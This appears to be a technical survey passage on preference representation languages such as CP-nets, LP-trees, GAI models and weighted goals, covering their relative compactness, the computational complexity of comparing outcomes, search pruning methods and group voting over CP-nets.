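Generalised CP-nets are more compact than CP-nets because their conditions don't have to list every combination of the parents' values. Suppose a guest wants dessert exactly when all of 19 other wishes are granted. A generalised CP-net can express this in 39 statements: 19 for the other wishes, one of the form "if all are granted, dessert", and 19 of the form "if this one is not granted, no dessert". A CP-net needs a table with 524,288 rows for the dessert, one for each combination of the other wishes.

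How LP-trees compare depends on which relation one chooses. Fargier and Mengin show how to convert any LP-tree into conditional statements. Each entry in a node's table becomes a statement whose condition describes the branch and whose free features are those not yet decided. The result is only polynomially longer than the tree, so conditional statements are at least as compact as LP-trees. The guest with 20 independent wishes shows that they are strictly more compact. Twenty statements express this guest's preference relation, in which dinners with different strengths are incomparable.

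An LP-tree for this relation must have all 20 features at its root, so the root's table explicitly lists the relation over 1,048,576 dinners. Suppose the root had only some of the features, and take two dinners, one better on the root's features and worse on the others. These dinners are incomparable, so the root's table cannot rank their root values. But then the tree also cannot rank two dinners that have those same root values and agree on every other feature, even though one grants more wishes.

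This relation has a CP-net with 20 rows, so CP-nets can be exponentially shorter than LP-trees. The reverse can also hold when an LP-tree uses formulas as conditions. For example, the original dinner ranking, in which the preferred wine depends on the dish, can be extended to 20 features so that the preferred value of each further feature flips whenever any earlier feature changes. Adjacent outcomes in this ranking differ in exactly one feature, so a CP-net can produce it, but the net needs all 1,048,575 rows. The LP-tree needs one branch with 20 nodes and 39 rules, each with a short parity condition.

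### Utility functions and weighted formulas

The extended version of this comparison, by Fargier, Mengel and Mengin (2023), adds GAI models, which represent a utility function as a sum of small tables. GAI models can express only complete preorders, so they cannot always replace conditional statements. Among the relations that both can express, some need an exponentially longer GAI model, and others need exponentially longer conditional statements.

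GAI models encode the ranking of pairs of opposite outcomes more compactly than conditional statements do. The ranking's 19 goals become 19 tables over two features each, with 76 numbers in total. Expressing the same ranking takes at least 524,288 conditional statements, by the same argument as for *ceteris paribus* statements.

An example in the other direction ranks 19 features lexicographically and makes the preferred value of the twentieth depend on the parity of the others. Twenty-one statements encode this, but a GAI model needs a table over all 20 features, which has 1,048,576 entries. Suppose instead that every table leaves out some feature. For each setting of the first 19 features, take the utility with the twentieth true minus the utility with it false. This difference has one sign for even settings and the opposite sign for odd ones, so adding the differences for even settings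 and subtracting those for odd ones gives a nonzero total. But a table that leaves out a feature contributes each of its entries equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so the total is zero, a contradiction.

For weighted goals, the length of an encoding depends on which connectives the goals may use. Suppose someone gets utility 1 from having at least one of 20 goods, and 0 otherwise. A single goal, the "or" of the 20 goods, encodes this. If goals may join goods only with "and", the encoding is unique, and it gives each of the 1,048,575 non-empty sets of goods a weight of 1 if its size is odd and −1 if it is even. Choosing other utilities with the same ranking doesn't shorten the encoding. The relation has only two levels, so any other utility function for it is this one multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant, and none of those weights becomes zero.

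Goals that use only "or" have the opposite weakness. Representing a utility of 1 for having all 20 goods and 0 otherwise takes one "and" goal but 1,048,575 "or" goals. So neither language is at least as compact as the other, and a language that allows both connectives is strictly more compact than each. Negation also saves space. One goal can express "none of the 20 goods" if "not" is available, but a language whose goals join goods only with "and" needs 1,048,576 goals, including the one that is always true.

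## What does a compact encoding cost when two outcomes are compared?

A CP-net with 20 binary features and at most three parents per feature fits in about 460 bits, but it describes a graph with 1,048,576 outcomes and 10,485,760 improving flips. An outcome α beats an outcome β if a path of improving flips leads from β to α. The obvious way to check this is to search outward from β, one flip at a time, until α turns up or no new outcomes remain.

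This search takes time proportional to the number of flips, so it is fast for the size of the graph. But each added feature more than doubles the number of flips, so the search time grows exponentially with the size of the net.

| Binary features | Flips in the graph | Full search at a billion flips per second | Memory to mark visited outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^7 | 0.01 seconds | 131 kilobytes |
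| 30 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 16 seconds | 134 megabytes |
| 40 | 2.2 × 10^13 | 6 hours | 137 gigabytes |
| 50 | 2.8 × 10^16 | 11 months | 141 terabytes |

With 20 features, a program therefore needs no clever method. The theory starts to matter at about 40 features, when it becomes important whether a program can avoid visiting most of the graph.

### Graphs with a short description

Complexity theorists studied this problem before CP-nets existed. In 1983, Galperin and Wigderson considered graphs encoded as a small circuit that takes the names of two points and outputs whether an edge joins them. They showed that even trivial questions, such as whether the graph contains a triangle, become NP-complete. In 1986, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that the complexity of harder problems rises just as much. Deciding whether some path visits every point exactly once is NP-complete for a graph whose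 edges are listed. For a graph given by a circuit, it is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, the counterpart of NP in which certificates may be exponentially long.

Deciding whether a path leads from one point of a graph to another is in P when the graph is listed and PSPACE-complete when it is given by a circuit. A CP-net is also a short description of a graph, since a program can read from its tables whether a flip leads from one outcome to another. But each arrow in a CP-net's graph can change only one feature, so finding a path may be easier than it is for circuits.

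The same jump occurs for other questions about preferences. Sauerwald, Meier and Kontinen (2025), in *On the Complexity and Properties of Preferential Propositional Dependence Logic*, study a form of reasoning in which "if φ, then normally ψ" holds when all the most preferred outcomes that satisfy φ also satisfy ψ. A program can check this in polynomial time if the order is written out in full. If the order is described succinctly, the problem is at least as hard as every problem in Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with the help of a solver for NP problems. It is complete for that class even when the order is lexicographic. Comparing two outcomes in a lexicographic order is easy, so the difficulty in that case comes entirely from the number of outcomes that may satisfy φ.

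### Trees and polytrees

For some CP-nets, a program can find a path without exploring the graph. The simplest case is a binary net in which every feature has at most one parent, so that the net is a tree or several trees. Boutilier and colleagues give an algorithm for these nets that never has to undo a step. It starts at β and repeats the following:

1. Set aside any feature that already has its value in α and has no children left. If no features remain, answer "yes".
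2. Among the remaining features, look for one that an improving flip can change and below which no other feature can improve. Flip it, or answer "no" if there is none.

The order of flips matters. Suppose we want to know whether meat with white wine (mw) beats fish with red (fr) in the dinner net. A program that starts at fr and flips the dish first reaches mr, the best dinner, where no further flip is an improvement. The algorithm flips the wine first, because the wine is lower in the tree. White is better than red with fish, so this flip leads to fw. The wine now has its target value, and flipping the dish gives mw.

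The chains of flips in such nets are short. A feature needs at most one flip of its own, plus one for each flip of a child, since a child may need its parent to take a particular value first. A feature therefore needs at most one flip for each directed path that starts at it, counting the path of length zero. In a tree over 20 features, at most 20 such paths start at any feature, so 400 flips are always enough.

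Boutilier and colleagues prove that some chain-shaped nets need a number of flips proportional to n², so no algorithm that writes out the flips can be faster in general. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) gives a test for trees that takes time proportional to n, which is possible only because the test doesn't write out the flips.

In a polytree, a feature can have several parents, but the graph has no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows. The evening-dress net is an example, with jacket and trousers as the parents of the shirt. Suppose the starting outfit is a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, and the target is a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt. Both the jacket and the trousers can improve, and neither is below the other in the net. Flipping the trousers to black makes the target unreachable, because black is always better for trousers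 and no improving flip can turn them white again. Flipping the jacket first works, because white then becomes the better color for the shirt, and flipping the shirt to white reaches the target.

An algorithm for polytrees therefore has to deal with wrong choices, but it can still do so in polynomial time. If no feature has more than κ parents, the time is of order

2^(2κ) × n^(2κ+3).

For 20 features and three parents, this is 3.3 × 10^13, about three million times the number of flips in the whole graph. If the two formulas were exact step counts, the polynomial algorithm would take fewer steps than the plain search only with 53 or more features.

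### Turning a formula into a CP-net

Testing dominance becomes NP-hard if the net may contain several routes between two features, ignoring the direction of its edges. The proof builds a net from a logical formula so that one outcome beats another exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Boutilier and colleagues used a construction with up to six parents per feature, and Lukasiewicz and Malizia found one that needs only three.

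For the formula x ∨ ¬y ∨ z, which has a single clause, the net has ten features, each with value 0 or 1. Each variable has two features, one for "true" and one for "false". Each of the three literals, x, ¬y and z, has a feature L, and the clause has a feature C.

| Feature | Parents | 1 is better than 0 when |
|---|---|---|
| Tx, Fx, Ty, Fy, Tz, Fz | none | always |
| Lx | Tx, Fx | Tx = 1 and Fx = 0 |
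| Ly | Ty, Fy | Ty = 0 and Fy = 1 |
| Lz | Tz, Fz | Tz = 1 and Fz = 0 |
| C | Lx, Ly, Lz | at least one of the three is 1 |

In all other cases, 0 is better. Let β be the outcome in which every feature is 0, and let α be the outcome in which the six switches and C are 1 and the three L features are 0. A chain from β to α has to change C from 0 to 1, which it can do only while some L feature is 1.

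Suppose x and y are true and z is false, which satisfies the clause because x is true. The chain then runs as follows:

1. Flip Tx, Ty and Fz to 1. These switches represent the assignment.
2. Flip Lx to 1, which is an improvement because Tx is 1 and Fx is still 0.
3. Flip C to 1.
4. Flip the other three switches, Fx, Fy and Tz, to 1.
5. Flip Lx back to 0, which is now an improvement because both switches for x are 1.

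That makes nine flips. Now suppose x and z are false and y is true, which violates the clause. After the flips of Fx, Ty and Fz, no L feature prefers 1. Flipping the remaining switches doesn't help, because an L feature also prefers 0 when both of its switches are 1. C therefore stays at 0, and the chain ends at a different outcome from α.

A switch never returns to 0, so each variable has exactly one switch that flips first. The construction therefore also works for formulas with many clauses. Clause features may rise at different times, but the L features for a variable can rise only between the flips of its two switches, so they all depend on the same truth value. Any chain to α therefore contains a satisfying assignment.

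If clauses may have a single literal, the smallest unsatisfiable formula is "x, and not x". One clause feature can rise only after Tx flips, and the other only after Fx flips, so no chain leads from β to α. No chain leads from α to β either, because the switches cannot return to 0. The two outcomes are thus incomparable exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so deciding incomparability is co-NP-hard.

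A formula with n variables and m clauses of three literals gives a net with 2n + 4m features and 2n + 20m table rows. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, that is 1,800 features and 8,200 rows. If this formula is satisfiable, a chain of 1,400 flips leads from β to α. A program can check such a chain almost instantly, but finding one amounts to finding an assignment that satisfies the formula.

### Acyclic nets in general

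If no variable occurs twice in the same clause, the formula net has at most one directed path from any feature to any other. Dominance is therefore NP-complete for binary nets with this property. It is also NP-complete for the wider class with polynomially many paths, where short chains are certificates.

For arbitrary acyclic binary nets, dominance is NP-hard and in PSPACE, but whether it is in NP was still open in 2022. Allen's conjecture would put it in NP, because it implies chains of length proportional to n². But Boutilier and colleagues cite an analysis by Domshlak according to which some nets with no limit on parents need chains exponentially long in the number of features, so the conjecture and the analysis cannot both be right.

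Exponentially long chains would not by themselves put the problem outside NP, because a certificate's length is measured against the length of the whole net, which can also be exponential. For example, if a feature depends on half of the others, its table is exponentially long.

### Nets with loops

If the graph of the net may contain loops, a feature can flip back and forth many times, so chains can become very long. A search still needs little memory, because it only has to remember the current outcome while it guesses the next flip. By Savitch's theorem, a search that guesses and uses polynomial memory can be replaced by one that doesn't guess and still uses polynomial memory, so dominance is in PSPACE.

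Goldsmith and colleagues prove that it is also PSPACE-hard by a reduction from planning. A planning problem consists of true-or-false facts, actions with conditions and effects, a starting state and a goal state. The question is whether some sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal, and Bylander proved in 1994 that it is PSPACE-complete. An action with one effect resembles an improving flip, since it changes one fact when certain others hold. The reduction removes the remaining differences step by step:

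1. Add a counter with as many binary digits as there are facts, and make every action increase it. No state can then recur, so the actions contain no loops.
2. Replace each action that has q effects by up to 2q + 1 small actions with one effect each. An extra fact records which action is under way, so that two actions cannot mix.
3. Turn each small action into a preference rule: under the action's conditions, the new value is better than the old one. Plans then correspond exactly to chains of flips.
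4. Give every feature a copy, because a CP-net must rank the values of each feature in every case and the rules so far do not. When the originals and the copies agree, the only possible flips change a copy in a way the old rules allow. The original then has to follow before anything else can change.

Checking whether a net is consistent, meaning that it never prefers an outcome to itself, is PSPACE-complete for a similar reason. If the actions cannot form a loop, adding an action that leads from the goal back to the start creates a loop exactly when there is a plan.

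The result depends on how the conditions are written. With 20 facts and 50 actions, the steps above produce a net with 2,120 features, and each copy depends on all the other 2,119. A formula for this is short, but a full table would have 2^2,119 rows. The proof therefore shows that dominance is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets with formulas as conditions. Goldsmith and colleagues left open whether this still holds if each condition must be a list of values joined by "and", as in a table, or if the number of parents is bounded. If some cases may lack a ranking, as in generalised CP-nets, dominance is PSPACE-complete even when the conditions are lists of values.

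### Languages that need no search

LP-trees and most goal bases avoid these difficulties because a program can compare two outcomes without considering a third. It walks down one branch of an LP-tree, or evaluates each goal in a goal base on both outcomes. The tables in a CP-net rank only outcomes that differ in one feature, so to compare outcomes that differ in more, a program has to find a chain of outcomes between them.

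Fargier and Mengin analyze the computational complexity of several such tasks across languages of conditional preference statements. In the table below, consistency means that no two different outcomes tie, and equivalence means that two encodings describe the same relation.

| Language | Comparing outcomes | Consistency | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional statements of any kind | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
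| Generalised CP-nets | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | co-NP-hard |
| Acyclic CP-nets | NP-hard | always consistent | polynomial |
| Binary polytree CP-nets with few parents | polynomial | always consistent | polynomial |
| LP-trees with formulas as conditions | polynomial | polynomial | co-NP-hard |

For acyclic CP-nets, deciding whether two nets describe the same preferences is easier than deciding whether one outcome is preferred to another. A program deletes every parent that doesn't affect its child variable's preferences, which leaves a unique smallest net for each relation, and then checks whether the remaining tables are identical.

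With LP-trees, comparing two outcomes is quick, but testing whether two trees are equivalent can be hard. Suppose one tree ranks red wine above white if a formula φ about the other features is true and white above red otherwise, while a second tree always ranks white above red. The trees are equivalent only if φ is unsatisfiable. Fargier and Mengin note that testing equivalence becomes tractable if the conditions have to be in a standard form.

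For arbitrary conditional statements, testing whether two sets express the same relation is at least as hard as comparing two outcomes. This is because a set ranks o at least as high as o′ exactly when adding the statement "o is at least as good as o′" leaves its relation unchanged.

Fargier and Mengin state the polynomial result on equivalence for all CP-nets, but the argument from identical tables covers only acyclic ones. If a guest wants the wine to suit the dish and the dish to clash with the wine, improving flips form a cycle through all four dinners. A guest with the opposite wishes has the same cycle in reverse. If preference means "at least as good as", all four dinners tie for both guests, so the two nets describe the same relation although their tables differ in every row.

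For any set of conditional preference statements, a program can check in polynomial time whether any other outcome equals or beats a given outcome, because it only has to look for a single step from the given outcome to one at least as good.

### Compilation: paying in advance

If a program must answer many queries about the same person's preferences, it can do some of the work beforehand. Researchers first developed this approach, called knowledge compilation, for logic. The program translates the model once, off-line, into a language with fast tests, though the result may be much larger. Fargier and Mengin have in mind tools such as product configurators, which must answer while the customer waits.

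At one extreme, the program can store the whole relation as a matrix, so that each later comparison takes one look-up. The matrix takes 131 kilobytes for ten features, 137 gigabytes for 20 and 144 petabytes for 30. To fill it, a program can go through the outcomes from best to worst. The outcomes that beat β are those one improving flip above it, together with everything that beats them. With 20 features there are 10,485,760 flips, and each requires merging a row of 1,048,576 bits, or 16,384 machine words, into another. This takes about 1.7 × 10^11 steps, or three minutes at a billion steps per second. Since a search takes a hundredth of a second at most, the matrix saves time only after about 16,000 queries.

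Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no encoding of all acyclic CP-nets can be only polynomially longer than the net and also let two outcomes be compared in polynomial time, even if the translation may take unlimited time. The proof follows the one that separates distances from penalties, with the formula net in place of a goal base.

For 20 variables, one net with a clause feature for each of the 9,120 possible clauses has 36,520 features, still with at most three parents each. To test whether a particular formula is satisfiable, we set the features of its clauses to 0 in β and all other clause features to 1. Those set to 1 already have their target value and never need to flip, so α beats β exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

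The net depends only on the number of variables, while β contains the formula. By the Karp–Lipton theorem, short compiled versions of these nets would therefore imply that the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

This rules out a method that works for every net, but a particular net may still have a good translation. A program can also compile part of the answer in advance. Fargier and Mengin generalise conditionally acyclic nets to k-lexico-compatible sets of statements, for which some LP-tree with at most k features per node ranks all outcomes and agrees with every preference that the statements imply. If this tree ranks α above β, then β cannot beat α in the original relation, but the two may be incomparable. Such a tree can be exponentially large, and deciding whether one exists is co-NP-complete.

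### Faster searches in practice

Most practical methods still search but visit fewer outcomes. One way is to detect early that α does not beat β. In an acyclic net, the program can list the features with parents before children and find the first on which α and β differ. All of that feature's ancestors have the same values in both outcomes, so if β has the better value for the feature, α cannot beat β. The program can then stop after one table lookup.

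*Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) presents a divide-and-conquer algorithm for acyclic nets. In some cases, the algorithm can return "no" after a single check. If none of its simple cases applies, it reduces the query to queries on smaller nets.

Boutilier and colleagues propose two rules for pruning the search. The first, suffix fixing, again lists parents before children. Once the features at the end of the list have their target values, the search never changes them. This loses no solutions, because those features cannot influence the ones before them. If the last ten of 20 features match their targets, at most 1,024 outcomes remain to be searched.

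The second rule, which the algorithm for trees also follows, is to flip a feature only when no feature below it can be improved. In binary nets with at most one directed path between any two features, a search that follows this rule finds a chain whenever one exists. It can miss a chain if two directed paths connect the same pair of features, or if a feature has three values.

Another approach uses a score that rises with every improving flip. For the dinner net, the weighted goals from the penalty example give mr a score of 3, mw 2, fw 1 and fr 0. To check whether mw beats fr, the search starts at fr and can move to fw or mr. It can discard mr at once because mr already scores higher than mw. fw cannot beat mw, because its score is lower, so that comparison needs no search. Such a score can be built for any acyclic binary net by awarding points for each feature that has its preferred value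 and making each feature worth more than all its children together.

Laing developed a method of this kind, rank pruning, and tested it on nets with binary features and on nets with multivalued features. Laing compared it with suffix fixing and an older method called penalty pruning, and also tested combinations of the methods. The experiments measured the number of outcomes visited and the time taken. Rank pruning made dominance tests significantly faster and outperformed the existing methods.

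Laing's second method shrinks the net before the search begins. It removes features that cannot affect the answer, such as a childless feature with the same value in both outcomes, and then splits the net into unconnected parts. If 20 features fall into two unconnected groups of ten, the program can search two graphs of 1,024 outcomes instead of one with 1,048,576. This method also outperformed existing ones, and a program can combine it with pruning.

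The results of such experiments depend on which nets they use. Allen and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies generated their nets by ad hoc methods, which may have biased the results, and wrote an algorithm that draws nets uniformly at random. They measured the shortest chains between outcomes in these nets and, from the results, conjecture that the expected length is polynomial in the number of features for binary nets with full tables. Short chains would make answers easy to check, though a program would still have to find them. Random nets may also differ from real people's preferences, which presumably aren't structured like the clauses of a formula.

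Some applications can avoid dominance tests altogether. A website that lists 100 dinners only has to avoid placing a dinner below one it beats. Boutilier and colleagues show that the check on the first differing feature is enough for this in an acyclic net. For any two dinners, the check rules out at least one of the two possible preferences, and the pairwise answers never form a loop, so a program can always combine them into a single list. For m outcomes with n features, the time is proportional to n × m², which is about 200,000 steps for 100 dinners with 20 features.

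## What does it cost to find a best outcome or to combine several people's preferences?

Finding the best outcome of an acyclic CP-net takes linear time, although comparing two outcomes is NP-hard. Boutilier and colleagues call the method for finding the best outcome a forward sweep. It goes through the features, parents before children, and gives each one the value that its table ranks highest for the parent values already chosen, so it looks up only one row per feature. In the dinner net, the dish comes first, and its table ranks meat above fish. The wine's row for meat ranks red above white, so the result is mr.

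Finding a best outcome can take much less computation than comparing outcomes. In the 1,800-feature net that encodes a formula with 400 clauses, a sweep finds the best outcome with 1,800 look-ups, however hard the formula is to satisfy.

The result of the sweep beats every other outcome because a second sweep can start from any of them and reach it through improving flips. Starting at fw, for example, we change the dish to meat and then the wine to red. Each change is an improving flip because the feature's parents already have their final values. The chain has one flip for each feature on which the outcome differs from the optimum. No chain can be shorter, since a flip changes only one feature, so the number of these features gives the outcome's rank.

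Checking a proposed optimum is even easier than finding it. An outcome is the optimum exactly when no single flip improves it, and a program can test this with only logarithmic working memory, so the problem is in LOGSPACE, a class inside P. Finding the value of one feature in the optimum is P-complete. Malizia (2018) proves this in *More Complexity Results about Reasoning over (m)CP-nets* by building a net with one feature for each gate of a Boolean circuit, such that the optimum gives every feature the value its gate computes. Complexity theorists believe that adding processors does little to speed up P-complete problems.

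With goal bases, comparing two dinners is usually quick, but deciding whether any dinner satisfies all the goals is harder because it is the satisfiability problem. Both tasks are easy with LP-trees, where a program can find the best outcome by walking down from the root and taking the highest-ranked value at each node.

### Unanimity and majority

Now suppose that several people must share one dinner and each has a CP-net. In an example much like one that Lukasiewicz and Malizia use, there are three diners:

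- Alice has the original ranking, mr, mw, fw, fr.
- Bob prefers white wine, and wants fish with white and meat with red. His ranking is fw, mw, mr, fr.
- Chuck always prefers meat to fish and red to white. He puts mr first and fw last, and leaves mw and fr incomparable.

One outcome Pareto dominates another if every voter prefers the first to the second. It majority dominates the other if more than half of all voters prefer it, so a voter who finds the two incomparable counts against it.

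All three diners prefer mr to fr, so fr is not Pareto optimal, but the other three dinners are. There is no Pareto optimum, because Alice and Bob have different favourites. The dinner mr is a majority optimum, because at least two of the three diners prefer it to each of the other dinners.

A majority optimum need not exist, and neither need a majority optimal outcome. Lukasiewicz and Malizia prove this with four voters whose preferences, in dinner terms, are

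- mr, mw, fw, fr;
- mw, fw, fr, mr;
- fw, fr, mr, mw;
- fr, mr, mw, fw.

An acyclic CP-net can produce each of these rankings. Three of the four voters prefer mr to mw, three prefer mw to fw, three prefer fw to fr, and three prefer fr to mr. Every dinner therefore loses a majority vote to some other dinner.

### Five questions under each rule

For most questions about voting with CP-nets, the only earlier algorithms took exponential time. Lukasiewicz and Malizia determined the complexity of five questions under each rule, for acyclic binary nets with at most polynomially many paths between features.

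| Question | Pareto | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Does α beat β? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is α optimal? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Is there an optimal outcome? | always yes | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Is α the optimum? | in LOGSPACE | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
| Is there an optimum? | in P | Π₂ᴾ-hard, in D₂ᴾ |

Any voter's favourite outcome is Pareto optimal, because that voter prefers nothing to it and so the group cannot unanimously prefer something else. A Pareto optimal outcome therefore always exists, so deciding whether there is one takes constant time. A forward sweep through one voter's net finds such an outcome.

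A Pareto optimum must be every voter's favourite outcome, so a program only has to check that it is the favourite in each voter's net. Checking that an outcome unanimously beats all others is easier than checking that it unanimously beats one particular outcome, because the first check never requires a search for a chain of flips.

Checking Pareto optimality is already hard with two voters. The proof uses two copies of the formula net. For one voter, the features in the second copy can improve only after every clause in the first copy is satisfied. For the other voter, the copies swap roles. If the formula is satisfiable, both voters can reach the same better outcome by improving the features in both copies. If it is not, one voter's improvements change only the first copy and the other's change only the second, so no outcome is better for both.

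With one or two voters, a majority has to be unanimous, and checking whether an outcome is a majority optimum is in LOGSPACE. With three voters, it is Π₂ᴾ-complete. To prove hardness, Lukasiewicz and Malizia start from a formula over two groups of variables, X and Y, and build three nets, one per voter, and an outcome α. Outcome α beats every outcome that does not encode a truth assignment to X. When an outcome does encode one, the second voter prefers α and the third does not, so the first voter decides the majority. The first voter prefers α exactly when some assignment to Y, combined with that assignment to X, satisfies the formula. So α is the majority optimum exactly when every assignment to X can be combined with some assignment to Y to satisfy the formula.

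The table gives the exact complexity of every problem except deciding whether a majority optimum exists. Lukasiewicz and Malizia left open whether this problem is at least as hard as every problem in D₂ᴾ, the class of problems that amount to checking whether a Σ₂ᴾ condition and a Π₂ᴾ condition both hold.

### Which bounds carry over to other languages

The upper bounds above P use nothing about CP-nets except that every preference has a short certificate. If α beats β by majority, a program can verify it from a list of more than half the voters with one certificate for each. This puts majority dominance in NP for every NP-representation. The other bounds follow from it:

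- To prove that α is not optimal, one gives an outcome β that beats it, with the certificates.
- An optimal outcome exists if there is an α such that, for every β and every proposed set of certificates, the certificates fail to show that β beats α. This has the form of a Σ₂ᴾ question.
- An outcome α is the optimum if, for every β, there are certificates showing that α beats β. This has the form of a Π₂ᴾ question.

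Lukasiewicz and Malizia show that deciding whether an optimum exists does not require the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, even though the question adds an existential quantifier. This is because an optimum exists exactly when some outcome is optimal (a condition in Σ₂ᴾ) and every optimal outcome beats all others (a condition in Π₂ᴾ).

These bounds therefore also hold for LP-trees, for circuits and for goal bases that are quick to evaluate. They need not hold for cyclic CP-nets, where comparing two outcomes is PSPACE-complete. The results for the Pareto optimum do not carry over in the same way, because they depend on how easy it is to find and check each voter's favourite outcome.

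Lower bounds for CP-nets also hold for any other scheme that is at least as expressive and succinct as the nets in the hardness proofs, meaning that a program can translate those nets into it in polynomial time. Translating every voter's net preserves the voters' preferences and therefore the answer, so the question is at least as hard in the new scheme. This applies to generalised CP-nets, conditional preference statements and CP-nets whose features have more than two values.

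It does not cover P-representations, into which no such translation exists unless P equals NP. For P-representations, the table gives only upper bounds for majority voting, and the true complexity may be well below those bounds.

### Counting the largest group, or adding up ranks

In their 2022 follow-up, Lukasiewicz and Malizia analysed two more rules. Under max voting, α beats β if the voters who prefer α outnumber those who prefer β and also outnumber those who find the two incomparable. Rank voting adds up each outcome's ranks in all the voters' nets, and the outcome with the lower total wins.

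Suppose a fourth diner, Deborah, joins the first three. She always prefers fish to meat and red to white, so mr and fw are incomparable for her. Alice and Chuck prefer mr to fw, and Bob prefers fw. Neither dinner majority dominates the other, because neither is preferred by more than two of the four diners. Under max voting, mr beats fw because the two diners who prefer mr outnumber both the one who prefers fw and the one who finds them incomparable.

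| Question | Max | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Does α beat β? | Θ₂ᴾ-complete | P-complete |
| Is α optimal? | Π₂ᴾ-complete | P-complete |
| Is there an optimal outcome? | Σ₃ᴾ-complete | always yes |
| Is α the optimum? | Π₂ᴾ-complete | P-complete |
| Is there an optimum? | Π₂ᴾ-hard, in Σ₃ᴾ | P-complete |

Max voting is harder than majority voting because it compares how many voters prefer each outcome, instead of checking one count against a threshold. To confirm that mr beats fw under max voting, one must also establish that Deborah does not prefer fw, and the absence of a preference may have no short proof. A polynomial-time program can find the exact size of each group by binary search, using logarithmically many calls to a solver for NP problems. Problems solvable with that many calls form the class Θ₂ᴾ. The extra difficulty of max voting raises the problem of deciding whether an optimal outcome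 exists to the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, as Malizia proved with eight voters.

Rank voting is easy because an outcome's total rank is the sum, over all features, of the number of voters whose favourite outcome has a different value for that feature. A program can minimise this sum by finding each voter's favourite and giving each feature the value that is most common among the favourites.

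This method uses only each voter's favourite. Suppose only Alice, Bob and Deborah are at the table, and their favourites are mr, fw and fr. The votes go to fish and red wine, both by two to one, so fr wins with a total rank of 2, against 3 each for mr and fw and 4 for mw. But Alice and Bob both put fr last, so each of the other dinners beats it by majority.

### Voting on one feature at a time

Sequential voting avoids much of the work by settling one feature at a time and announcing each result before the next vote. With 20 binary features, each voter casts 20 one-bit votes instead of submitting a whole net. This works well if one order of the features suits everyone, but Alice needs to know the dish before she can choose a wine, and Bob needs to know the wine before he can choose a dish. Whichever feature comes first, one of them has to guess, and the group can end up with a poor outcome.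 Lukasiewicz and Malizia analyse voting on whole outcomes because it needs no common order.

Another approach compares each outcome only with its neighbours, the outcomes that differ from it in one feature. In CP-nets each of these comparisons is a table look-up, so a program can quickly check whether an outcome beats all its neighbours. Deciding whether such an outcome exists is still NP-complete, and an outcome that beats all its neighbours may lose to one that differs from it in more than one feature.

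Li and Vo, in *Choosing Combinatorial Social Choice by Heuristic Search*, shorten the search for a group choice by using the fact that a best outcome is easy to find. Their program fixes features one at a time and, for each partial choice, finds each voter's best way to complete it. The voters' scores for these completions give an upper limit on how good any completion can be for the group.

In one example, three voters rank the eight outcomes of three binary features, and the aim is to find the outcome whose lowest place in any ranking is as high as possible. With one value of the first feature, the search finds an outcome that the voters rank fourth, second and first. With the other value, at least one voter can do no better than fifth place, so the search never explores that branch. It creates six of the 14 possible partial and complete choices of feature values.

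The method always finds a winner when the group's score combines individual scores, for example by their sum or maximum. For rules based on pairwise majorities, it finds only an approximate winner. Li and Vo focus on approximate winners for these rules because they think an outcome that beats all others almost never exists when outcomes far outnumber voters. But such an outcome may well exist even then if the voters have similar preferences.

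### Voters encoded as circuits

*Complexity of Unambiguous Problems in Σ₂ᴾ* (Gilboa, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem of deciding whether a group of voters has a Condorcet winner. An outcome is a Condorcet winner if, for every rival, more voters prefer the outcome than prefer the rival. Each voter is a Boolean circuit that takes an outcome and returns a number, so a voter's preference between two outcomes can be tested quickly, and voters can have ties but no incomparable outcomes.

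With one voter, a program can find the highest value the circuit reaches by binary search, with one call to an NP solver per step. It can then use the solver to check whether two different outcomes reach that value. Deciding whether the best outcome is unique is therefore in Pᴺᴾ, also called Δ₂ᴾ, and is complete for that class.

With two voters, the winner must have the highest value for both, because it would lose to or draw with any rival that either voter liked better. It must also be the only such outcome. The program finds the two maximum values separately, so the problem is again Pᴺᴾ-complete. With three or more voters, this method fails because a winner need not be anyone's favourite and majority preferences can form a cycle. The exact complexity is unknown for every number of voters from three up.

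For an unlimited number of voters, Gilboa and colleagues define a class, PCW, that contains every problem reducible to this one. They prove that PCW contains Pᴺᴾ and lies inside S₂ᴾ, a class within both Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ. For a problem in S₂ᴾ, there are short strings x and y with these properties:

- If the answer is yes, some x convinces a polynomial-time checker whatever y an opponent submits.
- If the answer is no, some y convinces the checker whatever x an opponent submits.

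When the answer is yes, x can be the winner itself, but when it is no, a single y has to refute every possible claim. Gilboa and colleagues use a theorem of Erdős about tournaments for this step, and a counting argument shows why a short y exists. Say that one outcome challenges another if the other does not beat it. In any pair, at least one outcome challenges the other, so some outcome challenges at least half of its rivals. We put that outcome on a list, remove it and everything it challenges, and repeat. With 20 features, 20 rounds use up all 1,048,576 outcomes. If there is no winner, each outcome on the list also has a challenger, which we add. The list then has at most 40 outcomes and is enough to refute any claimed winner.

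The problem also arises outside artificial circuits. Gilboa later proved that it is PCW-complete to decide whether some way of dividing people into groups beats every other division in a vote, when each person judges a division by the total value they place on the others in their group.

### What makes majority voting hard

For CP-nets, deciding whether a majority optimum exists is Π₂ᴾ-hard. For circuits, the corresponding problem is in S₂ᴾ, so it is not Π₂ᴾ-hard unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. The two settings differ in the speed of the preference test and in how they treat outcomes that a voter does not rank.

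The list argument for S₂ᴾ requires only that a program can quickly decide which of two outcomes wins and that two outcomes never both win. Both conditions still hold when unranked pairs count against the challenger, as in majority voting, or form their own group, as in max voting. The bound therefore holds for every P-representation under all three ways of counting, with or without incomparable outcomes. A fast test is enough to remove the Π₂ᴾ-hardness, assuming the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse.

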